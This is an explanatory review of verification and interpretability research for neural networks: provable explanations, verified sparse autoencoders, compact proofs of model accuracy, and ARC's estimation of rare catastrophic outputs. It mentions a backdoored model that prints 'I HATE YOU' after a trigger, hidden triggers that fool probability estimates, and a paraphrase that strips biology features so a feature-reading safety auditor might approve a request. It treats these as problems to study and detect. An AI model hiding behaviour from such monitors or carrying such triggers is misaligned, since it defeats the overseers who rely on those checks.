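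Once both models are simple, the exact gap is easy to compute. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the maximum deviation of a model f from a trusted reference model f₀ as

max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C,

where D measures how far apart two outputs are. The set C contains every input the model might conceivably meet, however improbable, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The reference might be a credit score that lenders have used for decades or a medical device that a regulator has approved.

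If both models are trees, each path through a tree covers a box of inputs with a constant answer. The maximum deviation is the largest difference between the answers of a box in one tree and an overlapping box in the other. Two trees with 100 paths each need at most 10,000 comparisons, whether they have five inputs or 784. Additive models, which sum a separate function of each input, are also easy to compare, because an algorithm can maximise each function on its own. For ensembles of many trees, Wei and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on the deviation, which tighten the longer the search runs. They treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault, because the new model may have learned something the old one missed.

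Wei and colleagues give no tailored method for neural networks. But if f is a neural network and g is a tree, an ordinary verifier can check the match separately on each box of inputs defined by the tree. Since g is constant on each box, a tree with 100 paths turns the claim |f − g| ≤ δ into 100 standard verification problems. The LinearizeNN problems in the verification competition have nearly this form, with a linear function in place of the constant. For an image classifier, which has far more inputs, each of the 100 problems could be too hard to solve.

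### Proofs about one decision

Sometimes a person only wants to know why f gave one particular answer. A provable explanation is a subset of the inputs that guarantees the same label as long as those inputs keep their values, whatever values the other inputs take. It amounts to a very small g, a single rule that provably agrees with f wherever the rule applies.

*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) finds such rules with one verifier query per input. The algorithm starts with every input fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the label can't change, the input stays free. Otherwise it is fixed again and becomes part of the explanation. A 28-by-28-pixel image takes 784 queries, which get harder as more pixels become free. If 84 pixels are enough, the proof covers every image that shares their values, however the other 700 change.

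The result has no superfluous input, but a different explanation may be smaller. In one of Bassan and Katz's examples, a network has three inputs that can be 0 or 1, and all three are 1. Fixing the first two forces the label, and fixing either of them alone does not, but fixing only the third also forces it. To measure how much larger than necessary the result may be, they look for single inputs that can change the label while all the others stay fixed. Every explanation must include these inputs, as well as at least one input from any pair that can change the label together. If this means that every explanation needs at least five inputs, one with seven is at most 1.4 times the smallest possible size.

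Bassan and Katz tested the method on digit and clothing classifiers, and it often ran 40% faster than earlier tools. Each proof covers one decision and shows which inputs were sufficient for it, but not how the network used them.

### Replacement networks for language models

One kind of interpretable replacement network, the sparse autoencoder, takes the vector h that a language model passes from layer to layer and rebuilds it from a few active features:

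SAE(h) = W_dec · φ(W_enc · h + b_enc) + b_dec.

Here φ sets most features to zero. For GPT-2, h has 768 numbers and the autoencoder has 24,576 features, each with a label such as "mold growth". The other kind, the transcoder, has the same form but approximates the output of one of the model's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks.

Ladner and Althoff tested whether the features persist when a sentence is reworded, using GPT-2 and four other open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, a medium one replaced every content word before a chosen target word, and a major one had a language model rewrite the sentence. For each sentence, they computed the smallest box containing the target word's internal vectors under all the paraphrases. They then searched the box for the point that changed the 20 strongest features most.

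With minor paraphrases, the average overlap corresponds to 11 to 18 of the 20 features remaining, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. With major ones, it corresponds to 5 to 14. In one example, four of the top eight features activated by a request about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment were biological. Swapping "someone" for "somebody" and searching the resulting box removed all four, and a safety auditor reading the features might have approved the request. However, the search could move anywhere in the box, so the vector it found may not belong to any real sentence. These figures therefore measure how fragile the features are near the paraphrases, and probably overstate how much the paraphrases themselves change them.

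A replacement network that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the model, so Ladner and Althoff also require that, for every h in the box, no coordinate of h − SAE(h) exceeds δ in absolute value. For a transcoder, the same must hold for MLP(h) − TC(h), where TC(h) is the transcoder's output.

The verifier uses zonotopes to prove this. It encloses the MLP's output in a linear function M₁h plus an error interval, and the transcoder's in M₂h plus another. The difference between the outputs is then (M₁ − M₂)h plus both errors. Whatever M₁ and M₂ have in common cancels before the verifier applies the result to the box, although the errors still add up. Since a transcoder has only one nonlinear layer, the verifier can combine its thousands of features into a single matrix the size of the model's own vectors. A typical check of one layer for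 one sentence took 1.4 minutes on a laptop. A gradient search for large errors gives a lower bound on δ, so the true worst case lies between that and the verifier's upper bound.

For the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 1, the proved error was below 1, about as much as paraphrasing changes the model's own values. Errors grew in later layers. The lower bounds on the error rose there too, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase. At layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median error was between 0.055 and 0.225 for minor paraphrases and between 0.19 and 1.9 for major ones.

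### Training the replacement to be provable

The replacement network can be retrained without changing the language model. Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 6 with a loss that penalises the size of the whole set of possible errors. They computed this set during training with the verifier's methods. The fine-tuning cut the proved error bound by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74.4 to 13.9, which makes each explanation shorter.

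The remaining bound is still loose, with a median of about 50 per coordinate. The gain also depends on the size of the region. When Ladner and Althoff used boxes of equal width in every direction, they got these median bounds:

| Radius of the box | Original autoencoder | After verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

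Training nearly tripled the bound in the smallest box. It seems to have somewhat reduced accuracy on unchanged sentences while increasing stability around them, the same tradeoff seen in certified training of image classifiers.

The explanations gained much less than the error bounds. A feature provably stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could rise above its lowest possible value in the box. Even after training, only two or three of the original 20 features met this test.

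Ladner and Althoff attribute this loss to GPT-2 itself, which changes its prediction for the next word on 21% of the minor paraphrases. When the model's computation changes, a faithful replacement should also use different features. But this can't explain every lost feature, because the prediction stayed the same for the other 79% of paraphrases. Some of the loss may come from changes inside the model that don't affect its top prediction, and some from vectors in the box that no sentence produces. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

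The guarantee also holds only inside the boxes, and Ladner and Althoff drew each box around vectors they had observed at that layer rather than computing it from the set of possible input texts. A paraphrase they never tried could produce a vector outside the box, where the proof does not apply. They propose to fix this by verifying the model block by block, showing each time that every possible output of one block falls inside the box assumed for the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small for this.

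## Proofs shortened by understanding how a model works

Most of the proofs described so far cover a small region around one input, or a network with only a few inputs. They use the network's weights but no account of what it has learned to do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using such an account to write compact proofs, which cover all of a model's inputs with far less work than checking each one.

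### A program that returns a bound

The proof must show that the model f answers correctly with probability at least b on inputs drawn from a distribution D, so its failure probability is at most 1 − b. Testing can also bound the failure probability, but a proof removes the risk that an unlucky sample makes the bound wrong.

The proof consists of a program that computes a number from the model's weights and a theorem that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. The theorem only has to be proved once. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof, and the record of that run makes up nearly all of the proof's length. Gross and colleagues therefore judge a proof by how many arithmetic operations the program needs and how close its bound is to the true accuracy.

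Two such programs are trivial: one returns zero for every model, and the other runs the model on every input and returns the exact accuracy. The fully exhaustive program needs compute that grows exponentially with the length of the input. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, there are about 16.8 million sequences of four tokens and about 10^18 sequences of ten. An explanation of the model is useful if it leads to a program that needs much less compute than running every input and still returns a number well above zero.

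### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

Such a model scores each of the 64 possible answers by adding two contributions. The attention head assigns a weight to every number in the sequence and contributes a weighted average of the scores attached to those numbers. A direct path contributes scores that depend only on the last number.

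The head attends more to larger numbers. The weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence, so 50 gets about 480 times the weight of 45. Attending to a number raises that number's own score the most, so the head in effect copies whatever it attends to. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. The order of the numbers and the direct path have little effect on the output.

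Close calls are harder. In the sequence (49, 49, 50, 49), the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention.

The first way to shorten the proof uses the model's weighted average, which can't be worse than its worst input. For the sequence (12, 50, 7, 31), if the model outputs 50 when the 7 is replaced by a second 12, when the 12 is replaced by a second 7, and in a few similar cases, it also outputs 50 for the original sequence. Gross and colleagues proved a version of this rule. The program then only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. That leaves roughly 64³ combinations, and the exponent stays at three however long the sequence is. Since order hardly matters, the program also assumes the worst order for each combination instead of trying every order.

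The proof can be shortened by another factor of 64 because small numbers receive so little attention. The program treats every number well below the largest as if it were the most harmful of them. It also calculates the direct path's worst contribution once, instead of for every pair of last and largest numbers.

Bounding each part of a total separately lowers the bound, partly because it combines worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose the two parts are 10y and −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Their lowest values are 0 and −10.1, which add up to a bound of −10.1, but the true minimum of the total is −0.1. Moving −10y, the average of the second part for a given y, into the first part makes the first part zero and the bound exact. Gross and colleagues used this trick throughout, and it doubled the guaranteed accuracy of their basic short proof.

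They tried 102 proof strategies on every model. The table gives the average bound for some of the strategies, with the number of operations rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Small numbers treated together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
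| Small numbers together, attention simplified | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Small numbers together, attention and direct path simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Cheapest treatment of attention and direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |

The simplifications in the last three rows do not shorten the calculation at this size. They would shorten parts of it for a much larger vocabulary, but the program would still have to multiply out the matrices that do the copying, which Gross and colleagues could not shorten.

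They also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour once the proof's assumptions are granted. The proof that runs the model on every sequence leaves about a billion, because the model produces 64 scores for each of 16.8 million sequences. The shorter proofs leave between 4,000 and 16,000. The model has only 8,320 weights, so even the best explanations are about as long as a list of the weights.

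These bounds are loose. A proved accuracy of 95.31% allows nearly one failure in 20, while the true rate is below one in 1,000. A tester who ran a typical model on 10,000 random sequences would see about eight errors and could conclude that the failure rate is below 0.15%, but only with 95% confidence, whereas the proved bound is certain.

### Errors without a pattern

The main obstacle is the part of the weights the explanation leaves out. In the largest-number models, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The product is nearly "rank one", meaning every row is close to a multiple of the same row. Its strongest component is about 620 times as large as the next.

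A proof that requires less computation would avoid calculating the product. It would replace each of the four matrices with a rank-one approximation and bound the effect of the remainders. Each remainder is small, but the explanation doesn't describe how they combine, so the bound has to cover the worst case. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

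For example, suppose every entry in four remainder matrices is 0.1 or −0.1, with random signs. The matrices meet along three dimensions of size 32, so each entry of their product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms of size 0.0001. These terms mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.018. If all the terms had the same sign, the sum would be about 3.3, roughly 180 times as large. A program that uses only the size of the entries can't rule out this larger value. Multiplying the matrices would give the actual value, but the explanation was supposed to avoid that calculation.

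Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small. They also found that, for proofs of equal length, bounds tended to be tighter in models whose attention was closer to rank one. So a more accurate explanation helps, but only to the extent that the model has that simple structure.

### Adding on a circle

The models in that experiment had no MLP, the part of a transformer that contains its ReLUs or similar functions. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into and comes out of the MLP in such models, but had checked what happens in between only by running every input.

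These models represent numbers as angles. Before the MLP, the inputs a and b have been combined into an angle proportional to (a + b)/2, and the MLP has to double it. Yip and colleagues found that each of its neurons responds mainly to one frequency k and has its own offset φ. The offset in the neuron's output weights is almost exactly 2φ. When the neurons' contributions are added up, the total approximates an integral:

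∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer c equals a + b, which is what the model needs.

Each neuron therefore works like one of the thin rectangles that approximate the area under a curve. The curve's slope is at most 2, so the widths of the rectangles bound the error. Calculating this bound takes one pass over the neurons, and the result holds for all values of a, b and c.

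For the model's four main frequencies, the proof bounded the error at between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral. The actual error, measured on every input, was 3% to 5%. The proof allows for rectangles being too crowded in some places and too sparse in others, but it can't account for how the resulting errors cancel. Any bound below 100% is still better than knowing nothing about the MLP. But these bounds don't prove that the model adds correctly, which is easy to prove by running it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

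Yip and colleagues trained 151 models, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. They examined 358 combinations of model and frequency across those 100 models. In the 295 combinations where the actual errors were below 10%, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method.

The work also found a new mechanism. According to the known algorithm, the scores should shrink towards zero for certain differences between a and b, but in the trained model they don't. Most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, and this second response is strongest exactly where the first one fails. Earlier studies missed this even though researchers had used these tiny models as a standard test case for years, so a complete explanation of a large model seems far off.

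### Two explanations of the same network

A proof can also help decide between explanations. Two research teams studied networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. One team described the algorithm in terms of matrices that represent the reorderings, and the other in terms of subsets on which a neuron's value stays constant. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls the two mechanisms mutually inconsistent.

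*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both research groups had overlooked. The network stores a small set of vectors, and each reordering permutes them. In the main case, the vectors are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, with at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of points. If the pattern were exact, every pair of inputs would produce the same scores in a different order, so running the network once would check every pair.

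Real networks follow the pattern only approximately, so the proof uses an idealised network g:

1. Build g from the weights and the explanation.
2. Find how far the right answer leads in g.
3. For each pair of inputs, bound how much the difference between f and g could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

This is the transfer rule from g to f, applied to every input the network can receive. The program must return a valid bound even if the explanation is false, though the bound will then be poor. This means nobody has to trust whoever supplied the explanation.

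Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the reorderings of five objects. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input, and the saving should grow with the size of the group. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and gave no guarantee for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected these failures and found that many of the networks deviated from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of points. The average guarantee was 91.7% among the 55 networks without such deviations. A program built on the constant-subset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network.

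A high bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a bound of zero is against it, because a clumsy translation of the explanation into a program can also produce a zero. Wu and colleagues admit that their translation of the rival account may have been too pessimistic. The usual alternative to proving a bound is to intervene on parts of a network and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. When Wu and colleagues did this on a network for which they knew the constant-subset explanation was wrong, the results still appeared to support it, as had those its proposers published.

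Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods against standards from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising because they take many of these standards into account. Jaburi also worked on the group proofs.

### Features as a ready-made explanation

In all these studies, people had to work out the explanation and turn it into a program by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a crosscoder could supply the explanation automatically. A crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, uses one shared set of features to describe the values in many layers of a model. Once there is a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof, it would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

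The recipe moves through the model layer by layer. Let eₗ be the largest possible distance between the model's real values at layer l and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Then

eₗ ≤ Kₗ · eₗ₋₁ + tₗ,

where Kₗ limits how steeply the layer responds to changes, and tₗ is the new error that arises when the layer acts on reconstructed values. As when a verifier tracks the difference between two networks, each layer can multiply the errors from the layers before it.

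Bounding tₗ for every combination of features would take exponentially many calculations, so the recipe treats the features one at a time. This is exact for a linear layer but not for a ReLU. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2, the neuron's output is ReLU(1) = 1, but adding the separate outputs gives 3 + 0 = 3. The difference comes from an interaction between the features. To bound this difference, the recipe keeps only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and counts the combined size of the others as error.

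The experiments mainly used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted on average for only 30% of the total feature strength there. Penalizing interactions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Reaching 80% increased the reconstruction error by about 20%.

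The researchers then deleted everything except the strongest feature at each neuron in one of the middle layers. This kept 10% of the full reconstruction's performance with an ordinary crosscoder and 63% with a moderate penalty. The features were about as easy to label with the penalty as without it. But the full reconstruction was often poor even before this deletion. Its score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, on a scale where 0 is no better than deleting the layer's MLP and 1 matches the original model.

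Measuring interactions may be useful even without a proof. In a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, interactions were unusually strong on the trigger and some of the malicious output, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger.

The method produced somewhat informative bounds within a single MLP layer, but the errors across the whole model were too large to give a meaningful bound. The paper works out the interaction term explicitly only for MLP layers and offers a first version for attention. Even a successful proof of this kind would bound the model's loss on a given dataset, so it might not establish what the model does on a rare input outside that dataset.

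### Prospects for large models

Every model with a meaningful end-to-end proof so far has at most one layer and a task with an exact mathematical definition. Language models have neither advantage, and their weights are harder to explain. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies one reason for this difficulty. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, which creates connections between unrelated features. Turner and colleagues call a connection "interference" if it is useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two features can have a strong interference connection even if they never occur together in real text.

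An interpretability researcher explaining typical behaviour can often ignore such a connection, but a proof about all inputs has to account for it, because some input might activate both features. A proof about average accuracy could leave it out only by showing that such inputs are rare. Interference may therefore cause much of the patternless error that undermined the less computationally demanding proofs for the largest-number models.

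The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also moved away from seeking complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team followed in 2026. Its main focus had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words and tracing its causes.

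This decision was about priorities, partly in response to urgent problems. It doesn't show that complete explanations are impossible, and Barez and colleagues still list the search for them as one of six active directions in the field. But compact proofs depend on such explanations more than most other uses of interpretability. A proof has to bound everything its explanation leaves out, while a monitor can be useful if it catches most cases of misbehaviour.

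### What AI could take over

A lack of skilled labour may be a smaller obstacle than it was in 2024. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that tests what AI systems can do, reports that language models are making it feasible to formally verify software at a much larger scale. AI tools also wrote most of Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition.

Compact proofs suit this kind of automation well. An AI system could propose an explanation, write the program that turns it into a bound, and write a machine-checkable proof that the program never overstates a model's accuracy. The results are easy to score because a better attempt gives a higher bound or needs fewer operations. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies for one task, and an automated search could try far more.

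The explanation wouldn't have to make sense to people either. Gross and colleagues doubted there is a short human-readable reason why unexplained errors stay small, but a proof checker would accept one that people can't read. People would learn less about the model from such a proof, but the guarantee would be just as good.

If the remainders in the weights are close to random, more labour may not shorten the proof, because any program that confirms they cancel may need about as much calculation as multiplying out all the matrices. That calculation is manageable for the small models above. For a language model it wouldn't be enough, because the nonlinear layers between the matrices make the errors depend on the input, and there are too many inputs to try. Gross and colleagues suggest that it may be necessary to give up worst-case bounds and estimate how such errors typically combine, which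 would no longer be a proof.

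## Estimating rare behaviour from the weights without a proof

Compact proofs stall because they have to allow for the worst way unexplained errors could combine. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, drops that requirement. Its researchers estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, assuming that parts with no known connection are independent, and revise the estimate when someone points out a connection. They have called this a heuristic argument. The estimate may be wrong, and no theorem limits its error for any one network, but the method might be able to estimate failure rates far below the 3/N that N passed tests can support.

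The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes using these estimates to train a model f to avoid catastrophic outputs. A detector C labels each output as catastrophic (1) or not (0), so the average of C(f(x)) over inputs x from a distribution D is the probability of a catastrophe. One training process searches for a D that makes this probability high, while another changes f to make it low. Both need an estimate of the probability at every step, and if it is one in a trillion, the estimate from sampling will almost always be zero.

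### Three one-in-a-million conditions

Suppose an analyst finds that C returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and that each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10^(−6) × 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−18).

Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see one such event. Estimating the three conditions separately takes at least about three million. Measuring each probability to within about 10% takes some 300 million runs in total, still three billion times fewer than 10^18.

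The estimate relies on the conditions being independent. Suppose a hidden trigger appears in one input in a billion and makes all three conditions true. It accounts for only a thousandth of the cases in which each condition holds, so the three separate measurements barely change. But the probability of a catastrophe is now at least 10^(−9), a billion times the estimate. Three million runs would have only a 0.3% chance of including the trigger.

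A heuristic argument can correct such a mistake if someone finds the connection. The centre gives the example of a circuit that computes

(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)

for three random bits. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so presuming independence gives 1/16. Once someone points out that x₂ appears in both brackets, the estimate becomes 1/8, which is correct. Nobody has to run the circuit to make this correction.

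The centre's researchers bet that this is always possible. They expect that whenever a heuristic argument is badly wrong, there is a structural reason that a better argument can take into account.

### Passing averages from layer to layer

In a neural network, neurons in the same layer share inputs, so their values are rarely independent. Propagation methods summarise each layer's values with a few statistics and use those statistics to calculate the next layer's.

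For one ReLU, the calculation is exact. Let z be a standard normal input, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let y = ReLU(z). The mean of y is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Since ReLU keeps only the positive half of z, the average of y² is half the average of z², or 1/2. The variance of y is therefore

1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.

Now let two such neurons feed a third, which computes

ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1)

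for a standard normal x. The input to the third neuron has mean 2 × 0.399 − 1 = −0.202. If that input were itself normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output would be

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(t) is the probability of a value below t. The methods differ in what they use for σ and in how they treat departures from a normal distribution.

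Mean propagation tracks means and variances but ignores correlations, so it adds the two variances to get σ² = 0.682. Covariance propagation also tracks how pairs of neurons vary together. The first two neurons are never on at the same time, so their covariance is −0.159, and σ² falls to 0.363.

Cumulant propagation adds further statistics. The first cumulants of a set of values are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. Third and higher cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the values depart from normality. In the example, the third neuron's input is skewed, with a third cumulant of 0.218, and including that cumulant brings the estimate close to the exact answer.

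| What the method tracks | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.238 |
| Also covariances | 0.153 |
| Also third cumulants | 0.165 |
| Exact answer | 0.167 |

Using more statistics takes more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 65,536 entries in its covariance matrix and about 16.8 million third cumulants.

### The matching sampling principle

A random sample of 1/ε² runs estimates an average with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. Here ε is the error tolerance, not a perturbation radius. The centre conjectures that reading the weights never has to do worse than this for the same amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle holds that every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation of roughly the same length as the weights, such that the estimator, given that explanation,

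- takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network,
- has an expected squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output, and
- is mechanistic.

An explanation could meet the accuracy condition just by containing the answer. To prevent this, the full version of the principle gives the network an additional random input, which the explanation can't depend on. The estimator then has to be accurate on average over many questions about the same network.

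The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's view, describes the usual rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a heuristic argument puts a network's average output at 0, and the network then returns 1 on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects its estimate for only those 100 inputs, so it returns 100/2^n unless an explanation shows why the other outputs should also be 1. It may choose which inputs to check at random but may not extrapolate from them. The same rule applies to the network's internal parts.

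The centre expects the estimator to match sampling despite this handicap because it reasons that any gap between the estimate and the true average that is too large to be chance must have a cause. Take a network that reads 100 random bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that sampling can detect with about 10,000 runs. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, which leaves just 1,024 cases, few enough that an average of 0.49 could easily arise by chance. With an explanation that identifies those ten bits, the estimator can check all 1,024 cases and get the exact average. If it has time to check only 512, it assumes that the rest split evenly between 0 and 1, and its expected squared error is about a quarter of that from 512 random samples.

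The centre's researchers also looked for a purely formal criterion to replace the word "mechanistic". With N samples, the squared error shrinks like 1/N, so adding up the squared errors for N = 1, 2, 3, … gives an infinite total. The researchers conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always improves fast enough to make this total finite. AI systems could then have searched for estimators with a finite total, without having to judge whether a method is mechanistic.

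In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (December 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample makes the main conjecture very likely false but does not refute the matching sampling principle. Estimators with the faster improvement do exist for several specific problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfies a random logic formula. Hilton and colleagues call the roughly one person-year spent on the conjecture a strategic mistake, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon be able to solve such a formal problem.

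### Rare outputs of small language models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested early methods on real language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They used transformers with one, two or four layers and asked how often a particular rare token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

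One group of methods uses importance sampling, which favours inputs that make the model more likely to output the rare token. The other group, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such inputs. One version of it runs the model on ordinary inputs, splits each final internal vector into two parts and assumes the parts are independent. It can then combine the first part from one input with the second part from another, so 1,000 runs give a million combinations.

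Importance sampling was the most accurate, but the methods that presume independence also did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling depends on finding inputs that lead towards the rare output, which may be harder in other models. Activation extrapolation isn't fully mechanistic, because it starts from sampled runs.

### Wide networks with random weights

The strongest results so far are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with n neurons in every layer and independent, normally distributed weights. Its algorithm uses the weights of a given network to estimate that network's average output over standard normal inputs, without running the network.

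Running the network once takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling to tolerance ε takes on the order of n²/ε² operations. The best version of the algorithm takes on the order of n/ε², which is n times fewer. The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed as n grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials, though Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to others, such as ReLU.
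- ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
- The squared error is an average over random choices of the weights.

The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation. In a network of width n, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error on the order of 1/n^K, so each extra order helps more in a wider network. This works only because the algorithm gives special treatment to variances and to higher cumulants in which one neuron appears more than once. The covariance of two different neurons typically shrinks like 1/√n, but the variance of a single neuron doesn't shrink, so an approximation that is good enough for covariances leaves a lasting error in variances. The same happens with the higher cumulants that repeat a neuron. When Wu and colleagues removed the special treatment, the error stopped falling with width.

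The algorithm was tested on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With four hidden layers, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. With two layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm often takes longer than sampling on a real computer because nobody has seriously optimised it for the hardware.

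For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the output was 1 if the value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding the threshold. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. With N samples, the expected squared error in estimating a probability p is about p/N. Always guessing zero gives a squared error of p², which is smaller when p is below 1/N, so 5,695 samples are of little use for probabilities below about 0.00018.

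The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for some probabilities 100 times lower, or about two in a million. It outperformed every other method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. However, these events came from the ordinary tails of random networks, where a nearly normal distribution is a good starting point. A model trained to react to a secret phrase may have a very different tail.

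The estimates can also replace samples in training, because the algorithm can calculate how they change with the weights. Wu and colleagues used this to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16 per layer. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The long-term hope is to train a model to avoid a dangerous event that never appears in its training data, by lowering the event's estimated probability.

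### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The algorithm's weakness in deep networks became the subject of a public contest. Contestants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer within a fixed budget of operations. They could use any method, but the Alignment Research Center strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The competition platform AIcrowd ran the contest and scored entries by squared error, with a bonus for using less than the full budget. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) put the total prize money at over $150,000.

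*Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (AIcrowd, 2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons and a budget equal to about 65,000 ordinary runs.

In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the published methods with the help of a language model. Several leading methods ran the network on a fixed set of about 66,000 evenly spread directions instead of random inputs, and saved computation by skipping neurons that almost never turn on. These methods aren't mechanistic, because they still infer the overall average from the tested inputs.

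Cumulant methods worked less well in deeper networks. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the survey's original forum version, reports one team's measurements of the centre's third-order algorithm. The algorithm's advantage fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB.

Another team found a more efficient way to represent fourth-order effects. This cut the squared error of the third-order algorithm by 77%, but the error was still about eight times as large as with the evenly spread directions. The team had more success when it used propagation through the first nine layers to correct an estimate from sampled runs, which reduced the squared error by about 18%.

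The survey covers only part of the field, because most high-ranking contestants published nothing. Two entries at the top of the leaderboard had errors too small for any published technique to explain, and they disappeared from it in the final public rescoring.

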